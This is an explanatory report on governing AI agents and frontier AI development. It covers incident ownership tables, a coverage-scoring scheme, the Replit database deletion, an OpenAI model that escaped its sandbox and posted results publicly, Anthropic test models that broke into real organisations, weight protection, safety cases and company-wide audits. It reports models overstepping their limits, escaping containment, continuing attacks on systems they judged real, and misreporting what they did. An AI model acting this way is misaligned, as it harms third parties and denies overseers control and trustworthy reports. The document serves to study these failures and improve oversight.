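The table gives each decision to one person at a time and states what happens if that person doesn't respond. This addresses a common objection to joint ownership, that when two people own something, nobody does. The objection is fair to the usual version, in which a document lists "engineering and security" beside every task and each team waits for the other when an alarm goes off at night. The word "both" should appear in the table only where a delay is safe, as it is for a restart.

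The table won't cover every decision, so the shop needs one executive to settle disputes between the owners and answer for the assistant as a whole. The shop can easily test the table by phoning the on-call engineer one evening and asking who may revoke the refund tool's key. If the engineer takes more than a minute to answer, the table isn't working.

### Iyer's scheme for finding the gaps

Iyer, an independent researcher, proposes a way to check such arrangements before an incident does. It describes a team's defences in five parts:

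- The ownership map lists who is accountable for each component, and for less obvious things such as the sequence of actions that an agent takes.
- Verification covers tests and other checks on the system.
- Escalation triggers are the conditions that raise an alarm.
- The authority map lists who may do what to contain a failure, such as rolling back a model.
- Monitoring is the set of events that the team can observe.

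Iyer then gives the team 0, 1 or 2 points each for detection, containment and escalation of a possible failure. Detection scores 2 if an alarm responds directly to the failure and 1 if the team would learn of it only indirectly or afterwards. Containment scores 2 if somebody can stop the harm directly and 1 if they can do so only partly or by hand. Escalation scores 2 if the failure has one clear owner and 1 if several teams would have to work out who owns it. A total of 0 to 2 is low coverage, 3 or 4 is medium, and 5 or 6 is high.

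The paper works through a model update that nobody outside the team notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the shop's teams runs a model that gives each order a fraud score between 0 and 1. The warehouse team's software holds every order that scores above 0.8. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the warehouse holds about 14 of every 10,000 orders. After an update the average is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.15, so the warehouse holds about 230 of every 10,000.

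Detection scores 0. The fraud model's scores stay within their declared limits, so the fraud team's alarms don't go off, and the warehouse software checks only that it has received a number. Containment scores 1 because the fraud team can restore the old model once a person has found the cause. Escalation scores 0 because the fraud team sees nothing wrong with its own system and the warehouse team sees strange input that it does not own. The total is 1 out of 6.

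Now suppose the fraud team's model is the same, but the warehouse team had allowed for variation, for example by checking how many orders it holds each day. The check would show the jump from 14 to 230, but only after some orders had been delayed, so detection rises to 1. The warehouse team also owns this check on its inputs, so escalation rises to 1. Containment stays at 1, which makes the total 3.

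Restoring the old model does not release the orders already on hold. Iyer therefore recommends giving somebody authority to repair the consequences in both teams' systems. Many recovery plans could benefit from this. Iyer also wants each boundary between teams to have a "jointly named" owner. This will work if the two teams agree on one person, but if each names its own, the boundary will still have no single owner.

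The paper's best real example of a boundary failure is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that did not involve a learned model. Its software treated people's averaged income as their actual income for each fortnight, and the scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts.

### How far to trust the scores

Iyer applied the scheme to three example teams. A conventional team writes ordinary software. In a hybrid team, AI makes recommendations and people approve anything irreversible. An AI-native team runs agents that act without approval at each step.

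| Team | Failures scored | Median total (out of 6) | Low coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| AI-native | 15 | 3 | 5 |

Iyer scored each team only on the failures it could have, since a team without agents cannot lose a database to one. This is sensible, but it affects the result, because the conventional team came out worst when Iyer scored every team on every failure. The 15 failures also appear to exclude those at the boundary between teams, such as the unnoticed update, because the paper's other five categories contain exactly 15. If so, the count of five gaps for the AI-native team is too low.

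Iyer wrote down what each kind of team has, and a program calculated the scores from those descriptions, not from observations of real teams. The AI-native team scores badly on ownership because Iyer defined it as having no named owners for its agents' tools, their sequences of actions or the boundary with other teams. When Iyer gave it those three owners and changed nothing else, all five low scores disappeared.

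Iyer acknowledges this and tested how much the other assumptions matter. The main finding held in about 89% of 2,000 random variations of the teams' other features, with the missing owners held fixed, so the result is fairly stable if the premise is true. To support the premise, Iyer offers one public incident for each type of failure and a panel of three engineering managers, only one of whom ships agents. The managers recognised nearly all the types of failure, which makes them believable, but a panel of three is too small to show how many teams lack owners.

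The totals also have weaknesses, which make the scheme more useful as a list of questions than as a measurement. Iyer says the points only show rank order, so a 2 need not be twice as good as a 1, but adding them treats a point for detection as equal to a point for ownership. Verification earns no points directly, so a team that tests every update could get the same total as one that tests none.

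### Scoring the deleted database

Iyer uses the Replit deletion as an example of an agent exceeding its limits but does not score it. The five parts apply to it roughly like this:

| Part | July 2025 | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Lemkin owned the app, but Replit controlled the database design | One person responsible for keeping the agent away from live data |
| Verification | Lemkin learned by accident that he could not enforce a freeze | Asking the agent for a forbidden change on a dummy database |
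| Triggers | Neither SaaStr nor Replit mentions an alarm | An alert, or a pause, before any command that deletes many records |
| Authority | Lemkin could roll back, but the agent's reply nearly put him off | Written recovery steps, tried in advance |
| Monitoring | Lemkin relied heavily on the agent's own reports | A log that the agent cannot edit |

Detection probably scores 1, because Lemkin found out after the data had gone. Containment also scores 1, for a manual rollback. Escalation could score 0 or 1, because Lemkin did get Replit to act, but by complaining in public until its chief executive answered. The total is therefore 2 or 3, which makes the case low or medium depending on how strict the scorer is.

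The most important change was removing the agent's permission to modify live data. Iyer's three scores don't account for this change, because they all concern what happens after something has gone wrong. Under the rule about failures that a team cannot have, the deletion would come off the list. A team should therefore first ask whether the agent needs each permission, remove any it doesn't need, and then score only the failures that are still possible.

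### Review against speed

Every approval in these arrangements slows work down, but the main reason to use a coding agent is to work faster. Amazon faced this conflict in March 2026, when its shopping site had several outages in a week. One lasted six hours and blocked checkout, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents.

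The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule about AI-written code would have missed the problem, because a person made the change. The shop has a quick check for whether a change to its assistant's settings affects money, data, tools or permissions, and that check would have had a better chance. For code, it should also catch changes that nobody can undo. It would cover the Kiro case too, and engineers wouldn't have to argue about how much help counts as "AI-assisted".

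Limiting full reviews in this way saves even more time on code than on settings. Suppose the shop's coding agent helps produce 100 changes a week, and a senior engineer needs half an hour to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a week, which is more than a full-time job. At €60 an hour for 46 weeks, that would cost €138,000 a year. If eight of the changes are risky by the rule above, reviewing only those would cost about €11,000 a year. If a deleted database would cost the shop €50,000, reviewing only the risky changes pays for itself by preventing one deletion every four and a half years. Reviewing every change would have to prevent almost three a year, unless it also caught many lesser faults.

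Reviewing everything may even be less safe, because a person who approves 20 changes a day, nearly all of them harmless, will probably start to skim. Targets for AI use can add to the pressure. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking their progress. A company that measures how much people use an agent should also measure how often somebody has to undo its work.

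Some controls take hardly any reviewer time. The shop can let the agent try a change on a copy of the database first, and it can delay permanent deletion. Replit now keeps a removed production database for seven days, during which its support staff can restore it. The shop would pay for a week's extra storage, but its engineers could work at full speed.

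## AI developers as users of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic train the models that their own staff use, whereas the online shop can limit what its agent may do but rents the model behind it. The two developers hold the weights, and a thief who copied them could run the model indefinitely without the filters that customers get. Both companies also run new models internally before release, when nobody has much experience of how the models behave. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, relaying an Axios report, describes some unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. Such a model can harm its developer or people outside the company even if nobody attacks it.

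Rules written for products can fail to cover developers' internal use of their own models. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases".

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described failures of a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and deployed internally for limited use. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service. It got out of its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it.

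The loss was small because the work concerned a public benchmark. But OpenAI lost control of one of its research results without being attacked, and the model might have published something more valuable.

OpenAI's safeguards relied on two assumptions that had held for earlier models. The first was that a model would stop when the sandbox blocked it, but the newer model kept trying for an hour until it found a weakness. The second was that checking each action separately would be enough, although a long series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved.

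OpenAI controlled the environment and could stop the model, and it paused access. It then added a monitor that follows a whole session, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user. A user who judges the alarm false can let the model continue. This is convenient, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the result. After a suspected escape, a security owner should also have to agree before the session resumes.

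OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier failures. It rated every failure the safeguards missed as low severity, including a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. That command did no damage only because it timed out, and an outside reviewer might have rated it as more severe.

The post does not mention any notice to the benchmark's organisers. It also omits the dates of the pause, the number of failures and the name of whoever ordered the pause. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published the post.

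### Anthropic's tests and the outside evaluator

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during testing.

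In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The environment belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models attacked real systems as part of the exercise. One reached several hundred rows of an organisation's live data, another published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one.

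The threat model assumed that an environment with nothing real inside it carried little risk. It overlooked what the model could reach from there.

Irregular had chosen a fictional company name that matched a real website. Anthropic had written the prompt and, to measure the models' full abilities, had run them without the safeguards its customers get. Neither company knew about the open connection. According to Anthropic, both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

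Anthropic wrote that it would fix the problems as if it alone were responsible. This is a good way to get repairs done, but other companies that hire evaluators still need to know who should have tested the connection. Anthropic's post does not describe the contract, and Irregular was still running its own investigation. To protect the victims, Anthropic also withheld their names and most of the transcripts.

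Either company could presumably have stopped the tests in April, when the earliest incidents happened, but nobody was watching closely enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and Anthropic would have had to check about 39% of all runs to raise that chance to 95%.

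The models could not be relied on to stop themselves. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs and continued.

### Telling the people affected

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations, but could reach only two of them. Neither had noticed the breach. If Irregular was using a similar environment for other customers, the four days between the halt and the notice mattered to those customers too.

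The delay was longer in a third case. In June, an OpenAI model accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and reported it to Australia on 10 September, after a further 10 to 40 days.

These dates do not establish whether the model was in training, under test or in ordinary use, what OpenAI's threat model assumed, or whether the model opened anyone's records. OpenAI was responsible for the model and could stop it, while the portal's operator could block the connection only if it spotted the intrusion. An operator that kept access logs for 60 days would have had no logs left from June by the time the report arrived. A developer should therefore send a short warning as soon as it has identified a plausible victim, and send details later.

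### What the companies changed

Some of the largest changes came before the July disclosures. In early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after concluding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* also dates the move to early April. Other changes concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

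| Change | When | Cost | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | Early April | Most new product features wait | Most teams meet the conditions for returning by early summer |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | April | About a month | It flags over 10% of them and reinstates them once fixed |
| Anthropic halts cybersecurity tests | 23 July | Tests of new models wait | Internal and external tests resume under new rules |
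| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | After the breaches | Several weeks | Most training resumes, but some environments stay paused |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | By mid-August | Two weeks | Its largest planned run was still on hold on 19 August |
| OpenAI extends live monitoring | By mid-August | About 20% more computing for the monitored work | By November, it covers all internal deployments that use tools |

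If each of the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on the new work, Anthropic gave up about 33 engineer-years of product work, assuming a 46-week working year. Researchers also left their usual projects to help. The engineers strengthened Anthropic's own systems, but Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The breaches began in the systems of one such company, Irregular.

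Outside evaluators must now, by default, test without internet access, check the configuration before each evaluation and monitor it live. Anthropic also wants prompts to instruct models not to use the internet, instead of stating that they have no access. This takes no extra effort, and the instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open.

*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, under new security requirements, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This takes the decision away from the user, but a model could still run for an hour after the first warning sign. OpenAI acknowledges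 significant costs and delays to its research, and many uses of its Astra models had to wait for more secure environments.

### Protecting the weights

An hour could be too long if a person or a model were copying the weights, because a 500-gigabyte file takes a little over eight minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights the way it can disable a stolen password.

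Controls that prevent the weights from being copied are therefore more useful here than alarms. Since April, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a thief who gets in still needs a way to get the weights out. This block also helps contain Anthropic's own models.

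Both measures make research less convenient, because staff have to request access they used to have all the time. The developer can reduce the delay by granting temporary access quickly for routine work, but exporting a full set of weights should remain slow and require two people.

The July breaches did not result from a failure of Anthropic's internal security, and the tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. A developer can therefore keep its weights safe while one of its models harms other companies.

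### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

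For Anthropic's tests, the main claim might have been that no run could harm an outside system, supported by the claims that the environment had no internet connection and that somebody could stop a run in time. Each claim needs evidence. A failed attempt to reach the internet from inside the environment would count as evidence that there was no connection, but the prompt's statement that there was none would not. Trying to connect would have taken minutes and might have exposed the mistake.

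On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such a safety case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

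*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case, and this counts in their performance review. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

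If three leaders each spotted half of all unsafe runs and judged independently, at least one of them would object to seven out of eight. But they all read the same document, and an omission could mislead all three, so the dissent is probably the more valuable step. Vetoes can also stop safe runs. If each leader independently vetoed 5% of safe runs, together they would stop about 14%.

A veto is useful only if its holder is willing to delay a release. Two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, according to a New York Times report republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates. The employees are unnamed, and OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. In the newsletter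 commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would add the board and technical staff to those who can veto a run. This seems wise, at least for the board, whose members do not run the training schedule.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they exclude both internal and external deployment, so they would not have applied to the long-running model once staff began using it. They may not have applied to tests like Anthropic's either.

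OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI has begun using safety cases and acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that this model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it has not lost all of the work. Meanwhile, customers keep the older model for longer.

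### Assessing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check whether AI developers follow their own rules. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because risk also comes from its hardware, its internal use of models and how its leaders make decisions.

A company might have strong product security but protect its trade secrets poorly. An auditor who tested only the product would find good filters and secure customer accounts, and would pass it. The auditor would miss the risk that a competitor or a foreign government could steal the training methods and build a similar model without those filters.

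The July breaches support the argument. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. An auditor who examined only the released product could therefore have given it a good report while the company's test models were breaking into other organisations. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask where else the models ran and who controlled them there. Even a company-wide audit might have missed it, as Anthropic's own company-wide security effort did.

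Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The first, which they recommend for frontier AI generally, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. The top two levels, which would leave little room for a company to deceive its auditors, are not yet feasible.

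One objection to outside assessment is its cost. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and one of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months. That is 24 person-months to assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developer. If the other three assessments were as large, the total would be eight person-years, not counting the time OpenAI's staff spend answering questions. A leading developer can afford this, but a small one may not be able to. Auditors also have an incentive to please whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period for people moving between auditor and developer, and urgently looking for other ways to fund audits.

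Developers also worry, with some reason, that each auditor who can read the training methods might leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Staff also need clear rules for sharing sensitive information. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of passing on such information, partly to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers say they acted within their duties. Whoever is right, such a dispute could make other employees reluctant to speak to an auditor.

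Auditors worry about having too little access. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise, because OpenAI gives assessors only what each evaluation needs.

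That limit is defensible for a narrow question, since someone testing a monitor does not need to see payroll records. It works less well for a company-wide audit, because an auditor who must justify each request in advance will struggle to find problems that nobody has anticipated.

Under the terms for publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could keep a warning like the one in the New York Times report out of an audit. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
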